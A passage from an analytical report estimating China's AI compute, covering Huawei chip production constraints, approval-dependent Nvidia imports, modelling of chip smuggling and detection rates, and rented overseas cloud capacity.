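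The range should reflect the disagreement with Bernstein. You et al. rely mostly on SemiAnalysis because its work is more detailed, and their 90% interval for 2025 is 450,000 to 620,000 H100e. This interval allows for the variation in published specifications for the 910B, which range from about 0.28 to 0.40 H100e. But even with the highest specifications for both chips, Bernstein's count is about 424,000 H100e, still below the interval. An analyst who thinks Bernstein has a reasonable chance of being right should start the range below 400,000.

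### Stockpiled dies and memory

Huawei made many of these chips from stockpiled foreign parts. Each 910C has two logic dies, which do the arithmetic, and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei got more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC in violation of export controls, and that Chinese firms obtained 13 million foreign HBM stacks. Samsung shipped 7 million of those stacks in the month between when the United States announced memory controls in December 2024 and when it began enforcing them.

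These parts provide no compute until Huawei packages them into chips, and then they show up in its production figures. Adding the stockpile to production therefore counts the same parts twice. The assumptions in Epoch AI's 2026 study of Huawei make it possible to follow the memory:

| | HBM stacks |
|---|---|
| Foreign stacks in China before the controls | 13 million |
| Huawei's share, at 80% | 10.4 million |
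| Used for about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs in late 2024 and 2025, including 20% packaging losses | 7.6 million |
| Left for 2026 | 2.8 million |

With the same packaging losses, the remaining 2.8 million stacks are enough for 280,000 910Cs, while the original 10.4 million would have been enough for 1.04 million. An analyst who added all 1.04 million chips to those Huawei had already made would count 7.6 million stacks twice. This double counting would add about 585,000 H100e, or nearly two-thirds of ChinaTalk's figure for domestic production. The leftover stacks belong only in a forecast of what Huawei will make next, not in an estimate of the stock at the end of 2025.

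Epoch AI forecasts 1.5 million Ascend chips for 2026, or 880,000 H100e. It estimates how many chips each source of memory can support. The H100e column in the table below is calculated from the chips' ratings.

| Chip | Memory | Units | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Lower-bandwidth memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
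| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The number of 910Cs is 430,000 instead of 280,000 because Epoch AI assumes smuggled memory was used for some of the 2025 production, which left more of the stockpile for 2026. It inferred the amount of smuggling from unexplained revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory and calls this estimate highly speculative. The stockpile should run out during 2026, so the 340,000 H100e in the second row won't recur in 2027 unless Huawei finds more foreign memory.

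### When two inputs limit output

A chip needs both dies and memory, so Huawei can finish only as many as the scarcer input allows. Before packaging losses,

finished 910Cs = min(logic dies ÷ 2, HBM stacks ÷ 8).

SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that Huawei had enough dies for 1,175,000 Ascend chips that year but would ship only 805,000 for lack of memory. For 2026, it expected enough dies for more than 5 million 910Cs but enough Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory for only 250,000 to 300,000. When one input is that much scarcer, uncertainty about the other doesn't affect the production estimate. Huawei would finish about 300,000 chips whether it had dies for 3 million or 7 million.

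The calculation is less obvious when the two limits are close. Suppose the dies are enough for 1 million chips, with a 90% interval of 500,000 to 2 million, and the memory has the same median and interval. If the two are independent and lognormal, a simulation that takes the smaller value in each round gives:

| | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Chips the dies allow | 1 million | 500,000 to 2 million |
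| Chips the memory allows | 1 million | 500,000 to 2 million |
| Finished chips | 795,000 | 440,000 to 1.38 million |

The median for finished chips is about 20% below the median for either input, because a shortage of either one limits production. Taking the smaller of the two medians would miss this drop, and adding the two ranges would give a median of more than 2 million, which is far too high. The drop would be smaller if the two supplies tended to rise and fall together, for instance because Huawei bought memory to match its dies.

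The limits can also change when a company redesigns its chips. SemiAnalysis thought that Huawei couldn't make even 1 million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM, and it considered slower memory unsuitable for leading models. But half of the 1.5 million chips in Epoch AI's forecast avoid the HBM limit by using slower memory. Huawei intends them for the first stage of inference, in which the model processes the prompt, because memory speed matters less there.

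Assumptions about timing can matter as much as the supply figures. To estimate how many chips Chinese HBM could support in 2026, Epoch AI started from SemiAnalysis's forecast of memory production. It treated the forecast as the year-end rate rather than the yearly average, and assumed that a memory wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. Together, these assumptions cut the estimate by a factor of four. Epoch AI also assumes that HBM remains the scarcer input through 2028. If dies or packaging capacity ran short first, its figures for domestic output would be too high.

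### Imports that depend on approval

Some components don't have a single most likely value. One forecast of China's legal imports in 2026 had a median of 230,000 B300-equivalents and a 90% interval of 0 to 300,000. If the B300, a recent Blackwell chip, counts as about 2.5 H100e, like the B200, the median is about 575,000 H100e and the top of the interval is 750,000. A lognormal distribution can't have this shape, because it never reaches zero and its median is always nearer the low end of the interval.

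The interval reaches zero because large imports of the H200 needed approval from both Washington and Beijing. If both agreed, China would import hundreds of thousands of chips. If either refused, it would import very few. An analyst can model this as

legal imports = A × V + (1 − A) × L,

where A is 1 if both governments approve and 0 otherwise, V is the volume with approval, and L is the small amount that gets through without it.

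Suppose there is a 70% chance that Washington and Beijing both approve, V is equally likely to be anywhere from 500,000 to 700,000 H100e, and L is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 50,000. The median is then about 557,000 H100e and the 90% interval is 8,000 to 686,000, much like the published forecast. The mean is about 428,000, even though no draw falls between 50,000 and 500,000. Reporting the two peaks and the chance of each is more useful than reporting a median and an interval. An analyst who starts with separate probabilities for Washington and Beijing can multiply them only if the decisions are independent, and the two governments often react to each other.

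The United States approved the sales, but China did not approve most of them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the American conditions, which included a cap on exports to China and Macau at half the volume shipped to American customers. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the United States approved sales to ten Chinese companies. In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries licensed by Beijing. Each company was thought to be allowed up to 100,000 chips under the American approvals, but most of these had to stay outside the mainland.

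CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that several major internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each. If "several" means three to six, that is 30,000 to 60,000 H100e, roughly a tenth of the forecast's median but still inside its interval. Beijing's total approvals could reach almost 200,000 chips, according to an earlier report that CNA cites. A model in which the governments either approve or refuse should therefore include partial approval as a third outcome with its own probability.

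Nvidia's revenue provides another check. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products (the generation that includes the H100, H200 and H20) to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. That would buy 80,000 to 109,000 H200s at $22,000 to $30,000 each, the range that You and colleagues use for the H100 and H200 in 2025. But Financial Express points out that Nvidia did not say how much of the revenue came from the H200. If all of it came from H20s at about $11,400 each, it would buy 210,000 chips, equivalent to only about 31,000 H100e.

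This revenue is hard to reconcile with the 600,000 H200s that, according to CNA, are stored in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval. At about $25,600 each, those chips would have cost around $15 billion, more than six times Nvidia's licensed sales for the quarter. Most may have been sold in other quarters or through other companies. The count could also be too high, since it comes from two unnamed people.

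The in-country total covers working chips, so the chips in storage don't belong in it yet. If the count is right, though, they equal a third of ChinaTalk's in-country total for the end of 2025, so a forecast for 2027 again has two peaks, one for each decision Beijing could make about letting them in. New sales are also uncertain. Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China, without giving a reason. Three days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he did not expect American policy to change, according to International Business Times' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*. The halt may not last, because Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the H200 sales, then returned as Nvidia's chief executive, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*.

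Legal imports may also shift to other products. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. The cards belong in the count only once they arrive, but an analyst who counts only data-centre chips would miss them even then.

### From shipments to a stock

The methods so far estimate flows. To get the stock on a given date, the analyst adds up past shipments and subtracts the chips that have failed or that their owners have retired:

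stock = sum over all past years of (chips added that year × share still working).

You et al. think AI chips typically last three to six years, but for simplicity they count every chip as still working, as ChinaTalk does.

Ignoring chip failures probably caused only a small error at the end of 2025. The main legal imports in ChinaTalk's count are about 63,000 H100e of A100s, 155,000 of A800s and H800s, and 224,000 of H20s. If every chip lasted exactly three years, all the A100s would have failed, removing about 14% of this total. If every chip lasted six years, nearly all of them would still be working. A steady failure rate of 5% a year (a placeholder, not a measured rate) would remove about 45,000 H100e, or 10%.

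The deduction is even smaller for domestic chips, because You and colleagues think the vast majority of Huawei's Ascends were less than two years old. Like the overlap between components, the deduction can only lower the total, so an analyst could sample it from a range of 0 to 15% for legal imports and perhaps 0 to 5% for domestic chips.

Lifespan will matter much more in later estimates. By the end of 2028, a three-year lifespan would remove all 442,000 H100e of these imports, while a six-year lifespan would remove little more than the A100s. Chinese owners probably keep their chips longer than American owners do, because replacements are scarce. CNA reports that by the end of October 2026 sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier. Few owners would scrap a working chip at such prices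 just because it is old, so most losses will probably come from failures.

New domestic production can add far more compute in a year than retirements remove. ChinaTalk's estimate for the end of 2025 was 904,000 H100e. Adding Epoch AI's estimate of 880,000 for Huawei's 2026 output gives about 1.78 million at the end of 2026, before counting that year's production by other Chinese chipmakers. Retiring 5% of the older chips would lower this by only about 45,000.

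## How is smuggling estimated when most of it is unseen?

Analysts start with the smuggling deals that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered, then estimate how much went undetected. They can study either end of the trade. Outside China, smugglers divert servers from the legitimate supply chain, usually through a shell company or a cloud company in Southeast Asia. Inside China, where selling restricted chips is legal, vendors resell them fairly openly on a grey market. Epoch AI built one model of diversion and one of resale. Every smuggled chip has to leave the supply chain and then reach a Chinese buyer, so both models estimate the same quantity.

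### From alleged cases to a total

The diversion model calculates

smuggled compute = alleged compute × share that really reached China ÷ detection rate,

where the detection rate is the share of smuggled compute that indictments or journalists have brought to light.

Epoch AI's April 2026 table lists twelve smuggling cases from 2024 and 2025, totaling about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases make up 89% of that compute. The other ten are much smaller, and the smallest involved a college student with six A100s. The median of all twelve is about 2,200 H100e.

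The alleged amounts need discounting because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived. AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that, according to the Supermicro indictment, a company in Southeast Asia ordered $2.5 billion of servers at the defendants' direction, and at least $510 million of servers went on to China. Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* notes that the $510 million covers only late April to mid-May 2025. Since the indictment also alleges that most of the company's servers ended up in China, Epoch AI samples the value of the diverted servers from between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion. For Megaspeed, it samples between 0 and 50,000 chips. It then multiplies all the amounts by a general accuracy factor with a median of 80% and a 90% interval of 61 to 94%.

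Taking the middle of each range gives:

| | Alleged (H100e) | After discounts (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 141,000 | 106,000 |
| Megaspeed | 111,000 | 55,000 |
| Ten other cases | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Total | 282,000 | 191,000 |
| Total × 80% accuracy | | 153,000 |

Later evidence seems compatible with these discounts. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that one of the three defendants has admitted conspiring to smuggle servers. His plea makes it much less likely that the case is unfounded, but it doesn't show how many servers reached China. In a separate Taiwanese case, 74 of 130 servers (57%) reached China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*.

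With about 150,000 H100e left after discounts, the total depends mostly on the detection rate:

| Detection rate | Total smuggled (H100e) | Of which undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million | 1.35 million |
| 25% | 600,000 | 450,000 |
| 60% | 250,000 | 100,000 |
| 80% | 188,000 | 38,000 |

The detection rate affects the total far more than any other input. Lowering it from 80% to 10% raises the total by a factor of eight. By comparison, at a detection rate of 25%, raising the accuracy factor from 61% to 94% increases the total from about 470,000 to 720,000 H100e, a factor of 1.5. The second most important input is how many Megaspeed chips reached China. The total is about 430,000 H100e if none did, and about 790,000 if all 50,000 missing chips did. That difference is more than three times the compute in dispute, because dividing by a 25% detection rate adds three undetected H100e for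 every detected one.

The main text of Epoch AI's report gives the detection rate a 90% interval of 10 to 80% and a median of 25%, but a note gives 10 to 60% and a median of 24.5%. The note's figures fit a lognormal distribution, since the geometric mean of 10 and 60 is 24.5. Using the note's figures instead of the main text's hardly changes the median total, but it raises the low end from 188,000 to 250,000 H100e.

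The full diversion model has a median of about 530,000 H100e and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch considers it almost certain that the true total is above 300,000, but the diversion model alone doesn't support that much confidence. If its results are roughly lognormal, about one draw in five falls below 300,000, because the discounts remove nearly half of the alleged compute before the division raises the estimate.

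### What the detection rate leaves out

Epoch AI based its median partly on detection rates it cites for other crimes: 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It considers chip smuggling more like fraud than drug smuggling, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can trace earlier shipments through the paperwork, whereas a drug seizure usually reveals only the drugs in that shipment. The analogy is reasonable, but it isn't precise enough to distinguish a detection rate of 15% from one of 40%, which would put the total at 1 million or 375,000 H100e, respectively.

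A single detection rate for all smuggling also hides a difference between large and small schemes. If investigators find 60% of the compute in schemes the size of Supermicro's but only 5% of the compute in small ones, the two largest cases imply about 215,000 H100e and the ten others imply 480,000, for a total of about 695,000. If investigators find 20% of the small-scale trade instead, the total drops to 335,000. The total could therefore depend mostly on the rate assumed for small cases, although they contain only about a sixth of the discounted evidence. Reporters have found many small sellers. The New York Times counted nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell restricted chips in August 2024, and its reporter spoke to 11 of them.

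The detection rate also has to match the date of the list. Cases surface slowly, so investigators had probably found less of the 2025 smuggling by April 2026 than they will have by 2028. For example, Diario TI reports that in October 2026 the US Justice Department announced the arrest of Earthmade Computer's owner over more than $300 million of servers allegedly shipped to China in 2023 and 2024. The case isn't in Epoch's April table. The servers would contain roughly 10,000 chips at about $31,000 per chip, the average in the Supermicro case.

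The model's allowance for undetected smuggling presumably covered these chips already, so the total can stay at 600,000 H100e. If they were H100s, the detection rate rises from 25% to just over 26%. Adding them to the list and dividing by 25% again would instead raise the total by about 32,000 H100e.

A new smuggling case should raise the estimated total only to the extent that it is surprising. ChinaTalk raised the lower bound in its simulation for 2025 in response to the Supermicro indictment, which moved the median from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e. Some increase was justified, since few people had expected a single scheme of that size. But the increase of 72,000 H100e is about half the compute in the case, which suggests that the earlier version allowed for too little undetected smuggling or that the new one counts some smuggling twice.

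### Counting sellers instead of cases

The resale approach estimates smuggling from the number of vendors and how much each one sells, so it doesn't need a detection rate. It comes from Grunewald and Fist's (2025) estimate of smuggling in 2024, published in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington.

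The Wall Street Journal reported about 70 Chinese distributors advertising restricted Nvidia chips, and its reporters made contact with 25. Grunewald and Fist searched three online marketplaces and found a similar number of vendors. Some vendors might have had no real chips or run several shops, while others might not have advertised. To allow for this, Grunewald and Fist used a 90% interval of 38 to 150 vendors, roughly half to double the number found. They assumed that vendors sold an average of 17 to 1,000 chips each per month, or 204 to 12,000 a year.

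If both ranges are lognormal, the medians are about 75 vendors and 1,565 chips a year. Multiplying the two inputs in a simulation (with 204 to 12,000 as a 95% interval, which is how Epoch AI treats it) gives:

| | Chips in 2024 |
|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 19,000 |
| Median | 118,000 |
| Mean | 221,000 |
| 95th percentile | 746,000 |

The result has a long right tail because the errors multiply. If both inputs are half their medians, the product is a quarter of its median, or about 89,000 chips below it. If both are double, the product is four times its median, or 354,000 chips above it. These outcomes are equally likely, so the errors don't cancel, and the mean is nearly twice the median. Anyone adding this component to others should carry the whole distribution forward, because the median alone leaves out the effect of the tail.

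Almost all of the range's width comes from sales per vendor, for which there is little evidence. Grunewald and Fist found that press reports implied an average of only about 200 chips per vendor per year, which they used as the bottom of their range. At that rate, 75 vendors would sell about 15,000 chips a year. They extended the range upward because reports also mentioned single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and because large professional smugglers may have escaped the press. Their marketplace search somewhat supports the higher numbers. They found 57 listings for servers and 75 for individual cards, and the sellers who stated their stock averaged about 1,200 and 400 chips respectively. Extending those averages to all the listings gives about 100,000 chips, but some listings were probably fake, and two brokers can advertise the same server.

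Brokers cause a similar problem in the model, because a chip that one vendor sells to another appears in both vendors' sales. According to the Financial Times' *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, distributors were selling B200s to companies that supply data centres, so chains of at least two sellers exist inside China. If a quarter of the chips pass through two counted vendors and the rest pass through one, the model overstates the total by 25%. An analyst can correct for this by dividing total sales by the average number of counted vendors that handle each chip.

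### The CNAS estimate and its 2023 predecessor

Grunewald and Fist added another route, in which smugglers set up real cloud companies in South or Southeast Asia and send China some of the chips they order. They assumed one to ten such companies, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40 to 99% of them. They gave a 75% chance that smugglers used only the small vendors, a 20% chance that they used both routes, and a 5% chance that the whole framework was wrong. They added random noise to account for that last possibility.

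The resulting estimate for 2024 has a median of about 140,000 chips and a 90% interval of roughly 20,000 to 800,000. Multiplying vendors by sales alone gives a similar estimate. The cloud route adds about 60,000 chips when its inputs are near the middle of their ranges, but nothing in most rounds of the simulation.

The 20% weight now looks low. The bulk orders in the Supermicro case, and those of Megaspeed if it diverted chips, are much closer to the cloud route than to small vendors buying from distributors. But many of those chips moved in 2025, so the weight may have been more reasonable for the year it was meant to describe.

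The two routes date back to *AI chip smuggling into China*, an October 2023 report by Grunewald and Aird for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They simulated what smugglers could achieve in 2025 if they aimed for large volumes and governments took no new countermeasures. Their medians were 1,500 chips through many shell companies and 14,000 through a few cloud companies. Their overall median was 5,500, with a 95% interval of 150 to 200,000. Epoch AI's later median for 2025 is 280,000 chips, which is above that interval. Nobody knows the true number, but even the low end of Epoch's 90% interval, 110,000, is 20 times the 2023 median. Also in October 2023, Fist and Grunewald gave even odds that more than 12,500 chips would be smuggled in 2024. Their estimate two years later was about 11 times that number.

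Grunewald and Aird published their forecast shortly before the October 2023 rule that ended legal sales of the H800, so it could not account for an important new reason to smuggle. The top of their interval was more than a thousand times the bottom, but it was very likely still too low. The interval covered uncertainty about the inputs, but not the coming change in the market.

### Do vendors have good years together?

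Epoch AI reused the vendor and sales ranges for 2024 and widened the number of vendors to between 20 and 200 for 2025. It also changed how the simulation draws each vendor's sales, which affects the width of the result a great deal:

| Drawing of sales in 2024 | Median (chips) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One average applied to every vendor | 118,000 | 19,000 to 746,000 |
| A separate draw for each vendor | 200,000 | 95,000 to 420,000 |

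Both versions have the same mean, about 221,000 chips. With separate draws, a few vendors with very high sales appear in almost every round and offset the many with low sales, so the total varies much less. The remaining uncertainty comes mostly from the number of vendors. Epoch considers the interval from separate draws unrealistically narrow and the one from a single average unrealistically wide. Its model is in between, with one random factor for the whole market and another for each vendor. This makes sense because vendors differ, and because if reporters exaggerated typical order sizes, the error would affect the estimates for all vendors.

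The same problem arises between periods. Epoch divides 2025 into the periods before, during and after the H20 restriction, which lasted from April to July. It allows for larger vendors during the restriction because a company called Gate of the Era reportedly sold almost $400 million of chips in that time. At about $42,000 per chip, that is roughly 9,600 chips in a quarter, or an annual rate of 38,000, and Epoch sets the 99th percentile for a vendor at 40,000 a year.

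Adding three independent draws would make the estimate for 2025 too narrow, since a high draw for one period would often meet a low draw for another. To see the effect, take three periods that each have a median of 50,000 chips and a 90% interval of 20,000 to 125,000:

| How the periods are linked | Median for the year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Always high or low together | 150,000 | 60,000 to 375,000 |
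| Independent | 165,000 | 95,000 to 290,000 |
| Independent, with a shared shock | 165,000 | 66,000 to 415,000 |

Splitting the year into three periods adds no information, but treating those periods as independent narrows the interval. The high end is then only about three times the low end, compared with more than six times when the periods move together. Finer splits would narrow the interval further, and an analyst who treated each week as independent would seem to know the annual total almost exactly.

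The shared shock is a random number that multiplies all three periods in the same round. Its size, sigma, is the standard deviation of its logarithm. The analyst chooses it to restore the missing spread:

sigma of the shock = √(intended annual sigma² − sigma² of the independent sum).

In the example, the intended sigma is 0.56 and the independent sum has a sigma of 0.34, so the shock needs a sigma of about 0.44. Epoch AI uses 0.5, which puts the shock between 0.44 and 2.3 in 90% of rounds. It chose this value to give 2025 the same spread on a log scale as 2024, which it had modelled with a single annual draw. The 2025 spread is therefore an assumption carried over from 2024. Including the shock is still better than assuming independence, because the main unknowns, such as how many vendors are real and how much they sell, probably didn't change much between April and August.

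Finally, Epoch allows for chips that never pass through these vendors because the end user arranges the import. It estimates that vendors and brokers handle 82% of smuggled chips, with a 90% interval of 57 to 96%, and divides the vendor total by that share. The share corrects for unseen chips as a detection rate would, but within the interval it raises the total by at most a factor of about 1.75. The full resale model gives a median of about 700,000 H100e through 2025, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Its median is about a third higher than the diversion model's, which is a small difference compared with the width of either interval.

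In November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that SemiAnalysis believes more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China. SemiAnalysis didn't give a chip count, but Tom's Hardware calculates from the chips' rated power that this could be about 2.1 million H200s or 1.5 million B200s. That is 2.1 million or 3.75 million H100e, both well above Epoch's combined interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. If the 1.5 gigawatts also covers the rest of the servers and their cooling, and these double the power per chip, the range is 1.1 to 1.9 million H100e. Epoch's estimate also stops at the end of 2025, while the SemiAnalysis figure may include most of another year. The SemiAnalysis figure is a reason to take the upper part of Epoch's interval seriously, but it can't replace Epoch's median without a chip count or a description of the method.

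### When two reports describe the same servers

The case lists overlap, so adding them together would count some chips twice. Five smaller cases, with about 9,300 chips in total, appear in both of Epoch AI's tables because the reporting covered both how the chips left the supply chain and who sold them in China. These duplicates are easy to remove because the names match.

The largest resale entry comes from the Financial Times, which used sales contracts, company filings and interviews to conclude that more than $1 billion of restricted chips had entered China during the H20 restriction. Epoch AI converts this to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e. The total includes Gate of the Era's $400 million, so adding the two would count about 17,600 H100e twice.

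Some of the $1 billion in sales that the Financial Times found may also be counted in the Supermicro indictment. The newspaper mentioned Supermicro servers repeatedly, and the indictment alleges that $510 million of them went to China in the same period. The two amounts use different prices. Epoch notes that grey-market prices can be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so the $510 million of servers could have sold for $765 million to $1.02 billion. The Supermicro scheme could therefore account for most or all of the sales that the newspaper found. But the newspaper also mentioned Dell and Asus servers, and independent smugglers could have bought Supermicro products elsewhere, so the overlap could be small.

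Adding the Financial Times figure to the diversion list would raise the alleged total from 282,000 H100e to as much as 326,000. Adjusting for an 80% accuracy factor and a 25% detection rate would then turn the extra 44,000 into about 141,000. An analyst should remove overlaps before dividing by the detection rate, because the division makes them three to four times larger. Epoch avoids this error by keeping the Financial Times sales out of its diversion list.

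### Could a second list replace the guess?

Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them and later catch a second batch. If a fifth of the second batch is marked, the first catch probably contained about a fifth of all the fish. This method is called capture-recapture, and its basic formula is

N = n1 × n2 ÷ m,

where N is the total number, n1 and n2 are the numbers on the two lists, and m is the number on both.

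For smuggling, one list could contain schemes from court records and the other schemes that journalists found. If 12 schemes were in court records, 15 in the press and 6 in both, the estimated total would be 12 × 15 ÷ 6 = 30 schemes. The two lists would contain 21 different schemes, leaving an estimated 9 unseen. The method also gives a detection rate from data. Court records would include 6 of the journalists' 15 schemes, which suggests that prosecutors have found about 40% of all schemes.

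The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't make a scheme more likely to be on the other. With smuggling, it usually does, because journalists write about indictments and prosecutors read the newspapers. Suppose there are 60 schemes, of which prosecutors have found 12. Journalists independently find a fifth of all schemes, also 12, and on average 2.4 of these are in the court records too. The formula correctly gives 12 × 12 ÷ 2.4 = 60. If the journalists then cover half of the remaining 9.6 indicted schemes, their list grows to 16.8 and the overlap to 7.2. The formula now gives 12 × 16.8 ÷ 7.2 = 28, less than half the true number, because the extra coverage makes the lists look more complete without uncovering any new schemes.

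Epoch AI's two tables would fail in this way. The diversion table has 12 cases, and the resale table has 6 if Gate of the Era is counted within the Financial Times total. Five cases are in both tables because the same reporting described both ends of the trade, so they are not independent sightings. The formula would give 12 × 6 ÷ 5, or about 14 cases, which would mean that almost nothing goes undetected.

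Differences between schemes also push the estimate down. A large or careless operation is likely to attract both prosecutors and journalists, while a careful one may escape both. The estimate could instead be too high if the lists overlap too little because they cover different parts of the trade, for instance if American prosecutors mostly see bulk orders and reporters in Shenzhen mostly see small shops. On balance, though, a capture-recapture estimate from court and press records is probably best read as a minimum.

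Even if the number of undiscovered schemes were known, the amount of compute they smuggled would still be very uncertain. Thirty schemes of the median size in Epoch's table would add about 66,000 H100e, while thirty of the mean size would add about 700,000. The mean is so much higher mainly because of the Supermicro and Megaspeed schemes.

Other sources don't yet provide a usable pair of lists either. C4ADS' procurement records count chips while its trade data count shipments, and the two cover different periods. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* uses national totals, which nobody can match to individual schemes. Serial numbers would solve both problems because they identify individual chips. If investigators collected 2,000 serial numbers from sellers' photographs and 3,000 from repair shops in China, and 12 matched, the estimate would be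 500,000 chips. That estimate would be too low if chips that need repairs are also more likely to be for sale.

Random inspections would avoid the problem of linked lists. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) proposed that BIS keep a register of exported chips and ask randomly chosen owners to produce them. If S chips are on the register and N of them are missing, the number of inspections needed to find at least one missing chip with probability p is

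ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − N/S).

If 10,000 of 1 million chips were missing, inspecting 229 at random would give a 90% chance of finding at least one missing chip. A larger sample could also estimate how many are missing. If owners failed to produce 50 of 1,000 randomly chosen chips from a register of 10 million, about 500,000 would be missing, with a 90% interval of roughly 390,000 to 610,000. Some of those might be in a third country or lost, so inspectors would still need to estimate the share that went to China.

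## How much rented foreign cloud compute should be counted?

Rented chips do the same arithmetic as owned ones, but the customer has much less control over them. The provider, or a government with power over the provider, can end the service. Aolani, a cloud company that serves ByteDance, says its customers don't own the chips or have any claim over them (The Decoder, *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*). A provider can also rent the same chips to different customers at different times, so two companies that each report access to a 10,000-chip cluster may be describing the same 10,000 chips. Rentals also vary in length. A start-up might rent a few hundred chips for a month, while the Carnegie Endowment reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity for five to seven years.

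### Capacity, contracts and use

An estimate of rented compute can refer to three different quantities. *Capacity available to rent* is everything that cloud companies could offer to any customer. *Capacity under contract* is the part that Chinese customers have reserved. *Chip-hours used* is the number of chips doing Chinese customers' work multiplied by the hours they run.

Suppose a data centre in Malaysia rents out 10,000 B200s, worth 25,000 H100e. A Chinese company reserves 6,000 of them for all of 2026 and keeps them busy 70% of the time. It uses

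6,000 chips × 8,760 hours × 0.7 = 36.8 million B200-hours, or 92 million H100e-hours.

Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives average use of 10,500 H100e. The site therefore has 25,000 H100e available, 15,000 under contract and 10,500 in use on average. If a second Chinese company rents 2,000 B200s for December alone and uses them at the same rate, capacity under contract on 31 December rises by 5,000 H100e, but average use over the year rises by only about 300 H100e.

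Capacity under contract is the right quantity to add to the other components, because the in-country total counts every working chip, whether busy or idle. It should include only chips that are in service on the date of the count. Customers who rent by the hour have no reserved capacity, so the analyst has to convert their usage into an equivalent number of chips. For example, 7.2 million H100e-hours in a 30-day month equal 10,000 H100e running constantly.

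### King's bounds

The two bounds that King published in May 2026 measure different things. Her upper bound is an estimate of capacity available to rent, and her lower bound comes from reported deals. She reaches the upper bound by subtraction:

| Step | H100e remaining |
|---|---|
| AI chips sold from 2022 to the end of 2025 | 20 million |
| Remove sales to China and to companies without a cloud business | 16 million |
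| Remove compute that US frontier developers use | 11 million |
| Sort through the buyers that Epoch groups under "Other" | 9 million |

For the third row, King includes data centres that opened as late as May 2026, because she assumes that new chips need at least three to six months of testing and commissioning.

The remaining 9 million H100e include chips that cloud companies rent to all their other customers worldwide and chips they use for their own products. Epoch AI says it is unclear how the largest cloud companies divide their compute between rental and other uses. Chinese companies could reach 9 million only if they took nearly all of this capacity, so the figure is a ceiling on supply with no probability attached.

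Treating the 9 million ceiling as a 95th percentile would badly distort the estimate. A lognormal distribution with a 90% interval of 670,000 to 9 million has a median of about 2.5 million, nearly four times King's lower bound, which she thinks is probably close to the true number if the reports are accurate. The ceiling is more useful for checking other estimates. ChinaTalk's median of 1.03 million would be 11% of the rentable pool, and the top of its range, 1.8 million, would be 20%.

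The lower bound isn't a guaranteed minimum either, because a reported deal may cover chips that haven't been installed yet. King also writes that renting could be raising China's AI compute by more than 60%. If the rented compute is 670,000 H100e, that implies a base of about 1.1 million, close to Epoch's count of official purchases and domestic chips. The increase is 37% if the base is ChinaTalk's in-country total of 1.8 million, which includes smuggled chips.

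### What the reported deals contain

Reports of individual deals often give the number of chips a customer will eventually get. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* describes a plan for Aolani to install 500 racks of 72 chips each, for about $2.5 billion. At the time, Aolani was operating only about $100 million of hardware, which would be roughly 3,000 H100s at $34,000 per chip. Counting the planned cluster as if it were running would therefore have overstated Aolani's capacity about thirtyfold.

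AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026) relays a Financial Times report from December 2026 about Nscale, a British cloud company. Nscale's customers include the Chinese internet company Tencent, which is to get access to 6,000 GB300s in Indonesia. The table also includes Tencent's earlier deal with a Japanese provider, which the Carnegie Endowment values at $1.2 billion, and INF Tech's rental.

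| Customer | Provider or location | Chips | H100e | Status when reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Japanese cloud provider | 15,000 B200s | 37,500 | Agreed in December 2025 |
| ByteDance | Aolani, Malaysia | 36,000 B200s | 90,000 | Planned |
| ByteDance | Indonesia | 7,000 B200s | 17,500 | Under consideration |
| ByteDance | Aolani, Malaysia | Up to about 3,000 H100s | 3,000 | Operating |
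| INF Tech | Abroad | 2,300 advanced chips | 2,300 to 5,750 | Operating |
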